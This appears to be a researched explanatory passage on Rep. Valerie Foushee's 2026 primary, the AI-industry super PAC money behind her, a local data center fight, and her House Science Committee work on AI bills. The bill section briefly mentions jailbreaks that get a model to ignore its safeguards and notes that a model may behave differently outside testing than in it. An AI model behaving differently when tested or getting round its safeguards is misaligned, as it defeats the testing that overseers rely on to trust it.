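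The PAC's website carries the slogan "Supporting Democrats who put people before Big Tech." Allam objected to the name Jobs and Democracy, saying, "They think we can't see right through it, but we do." Her last ad, released the day before the primary, linked the money to the US attack on Iran, in which the military had reportedly used Claude. Justice Democrats said AI spending would show voters that Foushee was closer to "Big Tech billionaires" than to her constituents. About 250 voters had already signed an open letter asking all the candidates to reject donations and super PAC support from the technology industry, and Allam agreed to do so. At an event on AI in late January, a high school student asked Foushee to refuse the industry's money. "I haven't pledged anything," she replied. "My only pledge is to my citizens."

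Allam's phrase "the AI lobby" lumps together two camps that were spending against each other elsewhere. The camp supporting Foushee favored more regulation than its rival. Still, Anthropic has its own interests in how the rules are written. Shaw points out that in 2024 the company lobbied against part of a California safety bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state enforce safety rules before any harm occurred.

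Foushee responded that she had no control over outside spending and that contributions did not influence her work. She did not legally control the spending, though her campaign had invited it through the red box.

On February 26, five days before the primary and within days of the PAC's first ads for her, Foushee issued a statement from her congressional office criticizing Anthropic. She called its "stepping back from key safety commitments" "deeply troubling" and said that "AI companies have a responsibility to stand by the safeguards they publicly embraced". She added that they should not weaken those safeguards under political pressure. The spending did not keep her from criticizing the company in public, but the statement is weaker evidence of how she would vote on a bill that Anthropic opposed, because she also had a political reason at that point to distance herself from the company.

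### Article One PAC

Less is known about Article One PAC. It appeared in late 2025 to support Tahesha Way, an unsuccessful House candidate in New Jersey whom AIPAC had hoped to help. When Dayen first reported on its plans for Foushee, its donors were unknown, and the only connection he found was to the House Democrats' campaign arm. Later press reports linked it to Robert Granieri, a billionaire and major AIPAC donor.

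If AIPAC was behind the $600,000, Foushee benefited from support she had publicly refused. The link to Granieri does not prove that AIPAC was behind the money, since AIPAC donors can also give to other groups. AIPAC's super PAC denied any part in the race. Foushee responded that her support for legislation to stop arms sales to Israel "speaks for itself".

### The Apex data center

A local dispute sharpened the argument about AI money. A developer, Natelli Investments, wanted to build a data center called the Digital Campus on 190 acres of farmland at New Hill, near Apex in Wake County. Its four large buildings would use about 300 megawatts of electricity, close to a third of the output of the nearby Shearon Harris nuclear plant, and have 100 diesel generators as backup. Bill Dam, a retired environmental scientist who lives about two miles away, told Dayen that the campus would use three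 times as much electricity as Apex and New Hill do. Residents worried about electricity bills, pollution from the generators and jobs lost to AI. The developer had not said which technology company would use the site.

Opposition to AI data centers was probably widespread in the district. In a January poll by Data for Progress, 63 percent of likely primary voters agreed that the centers generally hurt the community by raising utility costs and harming the environment, while 15 percent agreed that they helped it. Justice Democrats, which was supporting Allam, released the poll, and the wording named specific harms and benefits, so the exact numbers warrant some caution. But Chatham County had also just imposed its own one-year moratorium.

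Allam opposed the proposed data center and signed on to Sanders' proposal for a national moratorium. Foushee at first only called residents' concerns "serious" and asked for "rigorous analysis and transparency". In a video released on February 25, she said, "plainly, I do not support the proposed data center." She added that the decision belonged to local leaders.

She was legally right, since the developer needed local officials to rezone the land and members of Congress have no vote on rezoning. The candidates' real disagreement was over whether Congress should stop data center construction everywhere. Allam thought it should, whereas Foushee co-sponsored a bill for a federal study of the centers' effects.

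### The March 2026 result

Foushee won on March 3 by 61,779 votes to 60,607, a margin of 1,172. She had 49.16 percent, Allam 48.23 and Patterson 2.61.

Figures from Decision Desk HQ (2026) show that Foushee would have lost without Chatham County. Allam won Durham by 4.5 points and the Wake portion by 3.2, while Foushee won Orange by 7.8. Foushee won Chatham, part of which she had represented in the state Senate, by 25.7 points. Her lead there of about 2,400 votes was twice her margin in the whole district. Foushee may have lost some supporters under the new map, as Dayen wrote, but the map also added Chatham, which was not in the district when she and Allam first ran against each other in 2022.

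A losing candidate in North Carolina can request a recount when the margin is under 1 percent, according to Michigan Public's *North Carolina Rep. Valerie Foushee holds narrow lead over challenger Nida Allam* (2026). Foushee led Allam by 0.93 percent. Allam said on election night that she would request a recount, and Foushee said she would welcome it. But Allam conceded the next evening, before officials had counted all the provisional ballots, and her campaign confirmed to INDY Week that it had dropped the request.

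Allam wrote, "The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress." In a statement quoted in ABC11's *Allam concedes to Foushee in hard-fought Congressional race* (2026), she said Foushee now had a responsibility to earn the support of half the district. Allam wanted Foushee to back the moratorium, fight to abolish ICE and reject corporate PAC money. Foushee thanked voters for rejecting "baseless attacks from out-of-state groups" and listed regulating AI among her priorities.

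### Did the money decide it?

Allam would have won if 587 of Foushee's voters, fewer than one in a hundred, had chosen her instead. The $1.6 million of advertising could plausibly have swayed that many people. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign spending, told NOTUS that the advertising was "a huge help".

Nobody has shown that the ads won Foushee the race, and the timing of the votes does not suggest that they did. She led by about 6 points among early voters, some of whom had voted before the ads began, and her lead shrank as officials counted the election-day votes. If the ads had won her the race, one might expect later voters to favor her more. This is not conclusive, because early voters often differ from those who wait, and her lead might have shrunk further without the ads. The ads may also have lost her some votes by giving Allam an issue for the last week.

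Comparing the two primaries does not settle whether money mattered. Foushee won by 9 points when her side outspent Allam's four to one, and by 1 point when spending was much closer to even, as one would expect if it did. But the number of candidates had also fallen from eight to three, the district had changed, and Democratic opinion on Israel had shifted toward Allam's position. Support from an AI super PAC does not guarantee a win either. Groups linked to Anthropic spent millions supporting Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-sponsored an AI safety law, and he finished second in his primary in June.

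The spending clearly ended Allam's large advantage in outside money. The evidence does not establish Allam's claim that it "bought" the seat, but the margin was too small to rule that out.

### The general election

Foushee's Republican opponent in November was Mahesh "Max" Ganorkar, a businessman from Pittsboro. He had lost the 2024 Republican primary to Blankenburg, by 25,254 votes to 10,597, and Foushee then defeated Blankenburg in the general election, as the Associated Press reported at the time. Chapelboro mistakenly reported that Ganorkar had also lost to Foushee in 2024.

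On November 3, 2026, Foushee beat Ganorkar and the Libertarian, Guy Meilleur, with well over 60 percent of the vote. Democrats won control of the US House. When her third term begins in January 2027, she will be in the majority for the first time since she became a legislator in 2013.

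## Committee posts and work on AI in Congress, 2023 to 2026

Republicans controlled the House throughout Foushee's first two terms, so she could not chair a committee or decide which bills came to a vote. She worked on AI mainly through the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which she joined in January 2023. The committee has exclusive jurisdiction over NASA, the National Science Foundation, the White House science office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, including for AI. It also covers research at other agencies, such as the Department of Energy, according to her office's *Congresswoman Foushee Announces Committee and Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress* (2025). Bills that give NIST new work on AI therefore go to this committee, while bills that impose requirements on companies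 usually go to others.

In 2023 and 2024 Foushee was the ranking member, or senior Democrat, on the Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee. A ranking member gives the minority's opening statement at hearings, helps choose the minority's witnesses and can write to agencies to press for answers. The majority controls scheduling hearings, issuing subpoenas and bringing bills to a vote. Foushee also sat on the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, which covers aviation, roads, public transit and railroads.

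In 2025 she became ranking member of the Space and Aeronautics Subcommittee and joined the Energy Subcommittee. On the Transportation Committee, she joined the Aviation Subcommittee and the Railroads, Pipelines, and Hazardous Materials Subcommittee. Much of her work as ranking member was opposing the Trump administration's cuts to science, including at NASA. She was still ranking member on November 19, 2026, when she gave the opening statement at a hearing on space weather.

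Her most successful bill outside AI is the IMPACT Act, which she led with Max Miller, an Ohio Republican. It would support the development of cleaner and more efficient ways to make cement, concrete and asphalt. Foushee's *118th Congress in Review* lists it as having passed the House in her first term. It did not become law, so she and Miller reintroduced it, and the House passed it again on March 25, 2025, according to her office's *Science and Technology*. The second version apparently has not become law either.

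### The 2023 hearing and the AI task force

Foushee joined the House's debate on AI early through her oversight post. On October 18, 2023, her subcommittee held a joint hearing on managing AI risks. She called for better scientific methods of testing AI systems, with NIST in a leading role, and for federal funding of research into their risks and benefits. She also complained that the debate tended to "become fixated on dramatic existential risks, like the end of human civilization", which she considered speculative. According to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Ranking Member Foushee Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Risk Management* (2023), she accepted those risks as a subject for research but wanted bias, privacy, cybersecurity and disinformation to come first.

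In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created a task force on AI with 12 members from each party, including Foushee. Its leaders were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-chaired the 2023 hearing, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Chapelboro reported that on the day of the announcement Foushee co-hosted a discussion at North Carolina Central University with AI companies and Arati Prabhakar, the director of the White House science office.

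The task force consulted more than 100 experts and published its report on December 17, 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Rep. Foushee and Members of the Bipartisan House Task Force* (2024) lists the parts she "championed":

- a chapter on civil rights and civil liberties
- wider access to AI research and education
- a permanent National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers shared computing power and data
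- better tracking of the electricity that data centers use

Her own contribution to the report is hard to judge because 24 members produced it together. But she pursued most of these subjects afterwards, and the emphasis on access fits her earlier school board work on unequal results.

### The Expanding AI Voices Act

In August 2024 Foushee introduced the Expanding AI Voices Act with Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who then chaired the Science Committee. The act would "codify and expand" an NSF program called ExpandAI (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024), writing it into law so that the agency could not simply end it. The bill was meant to build up AI research and teaching at historically Black colleges, other minority-serving institutions, tribal colleges and rural colleges.

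The committee approved it by voice vote on September 11, 2024, along with eight other AI bills. Lucas argued at the meeting that AI research should not be "confined to the top 100 universities", according to the transcript in Hendrix (2024), *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. On behalf of Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, Foushee also offered an amendment to a different bill. The amendment, which passed, added historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions to the places where NSF should focus its outreach for AI scholarships.

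Open States lists no action on the Expanding AI Voices Act after that day. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended, and Foushee reintroduced it in January 2026 with Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican.

### The Democratic commission and the White House framework

By then Foushee was also a co-chair of the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. The commission is a party body, not a House committee, so it can recommend policy but cannot amend bills or send them to the floor. The role makes her one of the party's main representatives on AI.

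On March 20, 2026, the White House published a four-page framework for federal AI legislation. Foushee objected that it "lacks meaningful guardrails" and ignored the effects of AI on jobs, electricity costs and water. She also opposed its plan for federal law to override state and local rules, arguing that it made little sense to stop local leaders from acting while Congress had stalled. She added that House Republican leaders had "walked away" from the task force's bipartisan work (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Congresswoman Foushee Blasts White House AI Framework*, 2026).

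Three months later Republicans and Democrats on the Science Committee did agree on a set of AI bills, though on much narrower questions.

### The June 2026 markup

On June 25, 2026, the Science Committee voted to send ten AI bills to the full House. *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026), published by Foushee's office, presented three of them as introduced by her, but she was the sponsor of only one, H.R. 8893. Obernolte sponsored H.R. 9363 (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026), and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sponsored H.R. 9372 (U.S. Congress, *Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act*, 2026). Foushee cosponsored both from the start.

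#### H.R. 8893: labeling AI-generated content

H.R. 8893, the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, passed the committee 35 to 0. It deals with provenance, the record of where content came from and what has happened to it since. Developers can build this record into a file as a watermark or attach it as metadata. They can also store a digital fingerprint of the file in a database so others can recognize the file later.

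The bill became weaker as it advanced. The version that Foushee and two colleagues introduced in April 2026 would have required AI-generated images, video and audio to carry machine-readable disclosures of their source, according to S&P Global (2026). H.R. 8893, which she introduced on May 19, dropped that requirement and gave NIST 90 days to set up task forces on technical standards for identifying and labeling AI content (U.S. Congress, *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act*, 2026).

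At the markup, Foushee replaced the bill's text with a less strict version. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8893* (2026) would require NIST to support research and testing on detecting and labeling AI content, and to consult outside groups. NIST "may" set up the task forces but would not have to. It could not fund them from its other programs, and the bill authorizes no new money. Any standards would be voluntary, and the law would expire at the end of 2032.

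The bill would not require any company to label content, so Foushee's statement that it would "ensure Americans know when they are viewing or interacting with AI-generated content" goes well beyond the text. At best, the research would make labeling easier for companies that choose to do it or that a later law requires to do it.

Foushee probably narrowed H.R. 8893 to get it through. A 2024 bill of the same name never got past a subcommittee on commerce, according to U.S. Congress' *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2024). H.R. 8893 assigned work only to NIST, so the House sent it to the Science Committee alone, where Foushee had a seat and could work with the majority. The committee approved it in just over five weeks. Adobe, the Authors Guild, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and both branches of the Writers Guild of America supported it.

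#### H.R. 9363: a center for testing frontier AI

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, passed the House Science Committee 29 to 0. It would give a legal basis for five years to the NIST office that tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The office was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The bill would change "Standards" to "Security", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

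The center would test AI systems for risks to national and economic security, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would also study attacks on the systems, including jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. Companies would submit their systems under voluntary agreements. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), drafted three days before the markup, gives the center no power to regulate. It also bars federal, state and local governments from using the information a company shares to regulate the related activity. This might encourage companies to cooperate, but the bill has no penalty for those that refuse testing.

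In 2023 Foushee asked for better test methods from NIST, and the bill would provide for them. But its focus on weapons is closer to the catastrophic risks she thought were getting too much attention at the time than to bias or privacy. She may have changed her priorities, or she may see weapons as a more concrete danger than the end of civilization.

Funding was the main unresolved issue. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the maximum that Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also favored an increase and promised to work on the figure. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, since the bill would only authorize the spending.

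Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were also drafting a larger bill that would combine the center with preemption of many state AI laws. If the center reaches the floor in that form, Foushee will have to decide how to vote on a bill that joins a measure she supports with one she has opposed.

#### H.R. 9372: measuring data centers' use of energy and water

The third bill, on how to measure the energy and water that data centers use, including for training and running AI models, passed 34 to 1. Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, voted against it. "We can't really manage what we can't measure precisely," Subramanyam argued (quoted in Davidson, 2026, *House committee advances data center study bill*).

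Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9372* (2026), NIST "may" run a research program but would not have to, although Davidson reported that the bill would direct federal agencies to draw up standards. Data center owners would not have to report their use, and the bill would not limit construction. It would have given residents near the proposed Apex data center better ways to measure such a project's demands, but no way to stop it.

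Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had also wanted NIST to study the effects on surrounding communities. Roll Call reported that she did not propose this, and that she complained at the markup that Republicans had threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she did. Babin responded that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not assume the committee would consider every idea.

### Foushee's amendments

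Besides the new text for her own bill, Foushee offered six amendments that day. The records of the House Science Committee Republicans and the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* agree on the outcomes:

| Bill | What Foushee's amendment would add | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Music and visual content | Passed |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Research on explainability and interpretability | Passed |
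| AI Security and Innovation Act | Assessments of AI's safety for children | Withdrawn |
| CREATE AI Act | A requirement that the shared research resource's tools work together | Passed |
| Workforce for AI Trust Act | Support for independent AI testing | Passed |
| NSF AI Education Act | A legal basis for ExpandAI | Failed |

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers. It matters for testing because a model may behave differently elsewhere than it does in a test. The draft bill already mentioned interpretability as an area for voluntary standards, and Foushee's amendment added research on the interpretability of frontier systems.

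It is unclear why she withdrew the child safety amendment. Members often do this when they lack the votes or when the chair agrees to keep talking. Two other Democrats also withdrew proposals about children, one on verifying users' ages and one on parental controls. The committee did accept workshops on how AI in the classroom affects children.

The failed amendment concerned the same program as her 2024 bill, which a Republican chairman had co-sponsored and the committee had approved by voice vote. Less than two years later, the committee rejected the idea in a recorded vote. Republican opposition to diversity programs is one possible reason. The majority may also have wanted a smaller bill. The committee voted down an amendment from Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, for up to eight AI centers at community colleges and technical schools, even though the 2024 version of the education bill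 had included those centers.

### What happens to the bills

After a committee approves a bill, the full House and the Senate must pass it in the same form before it goes to the president, and the majority's leaders decide which bills reach the House floor. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the floor by September 17, 2026. The next day, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that the House had gone home early and would not return until after the midterm elections. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee announced no vote on H.R. 8893 in its *Press Releases* through November 19, so the bill was apparently still waiting for a vote in early December.

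H.R. 9363 will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Someone would then have to reintroduce it under a new number, and it would need committee approval again, despite this year's unanimous committee vote. The bill could still pass quickly in December, because the House can pass uncontroversial bills by a two-thirds vote with little debate. Leaders can also attach small bills to large ones that Congress has to pass. The 2020 AI law that H.R. 9363 would amend was enacted that way, as part of the annual defense bill.

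The same deadline applies to the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which Foushee introduced on July 23, 2026, with two Florida Republicans, Laurel Lee and Gus Bilirakis. It deals with web crawlers, programs that automatically visit websites and collect their content, often for AI companies. Some are disguised so that site owners cannot identify or block them. The bill would require AI-powered crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose, according to MediaPost's *Deceptive AI Web Crawlers Targeted Through Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Unlike the three bills from the June markup, it would impose a duty on companies.

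When Democrats take control of the House in January, they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Foushee's current posts expire with this Congress, and a ranking member has no automatic right to become chair. A subcommittee chair can hold hearings and set their agenda, powers Foushee has never had in Congress. But the AI bills of 2024 and 2026 went through the full Science Committee, so its new chair and the House leadership would have more control over their progress than any subcommittee chair.
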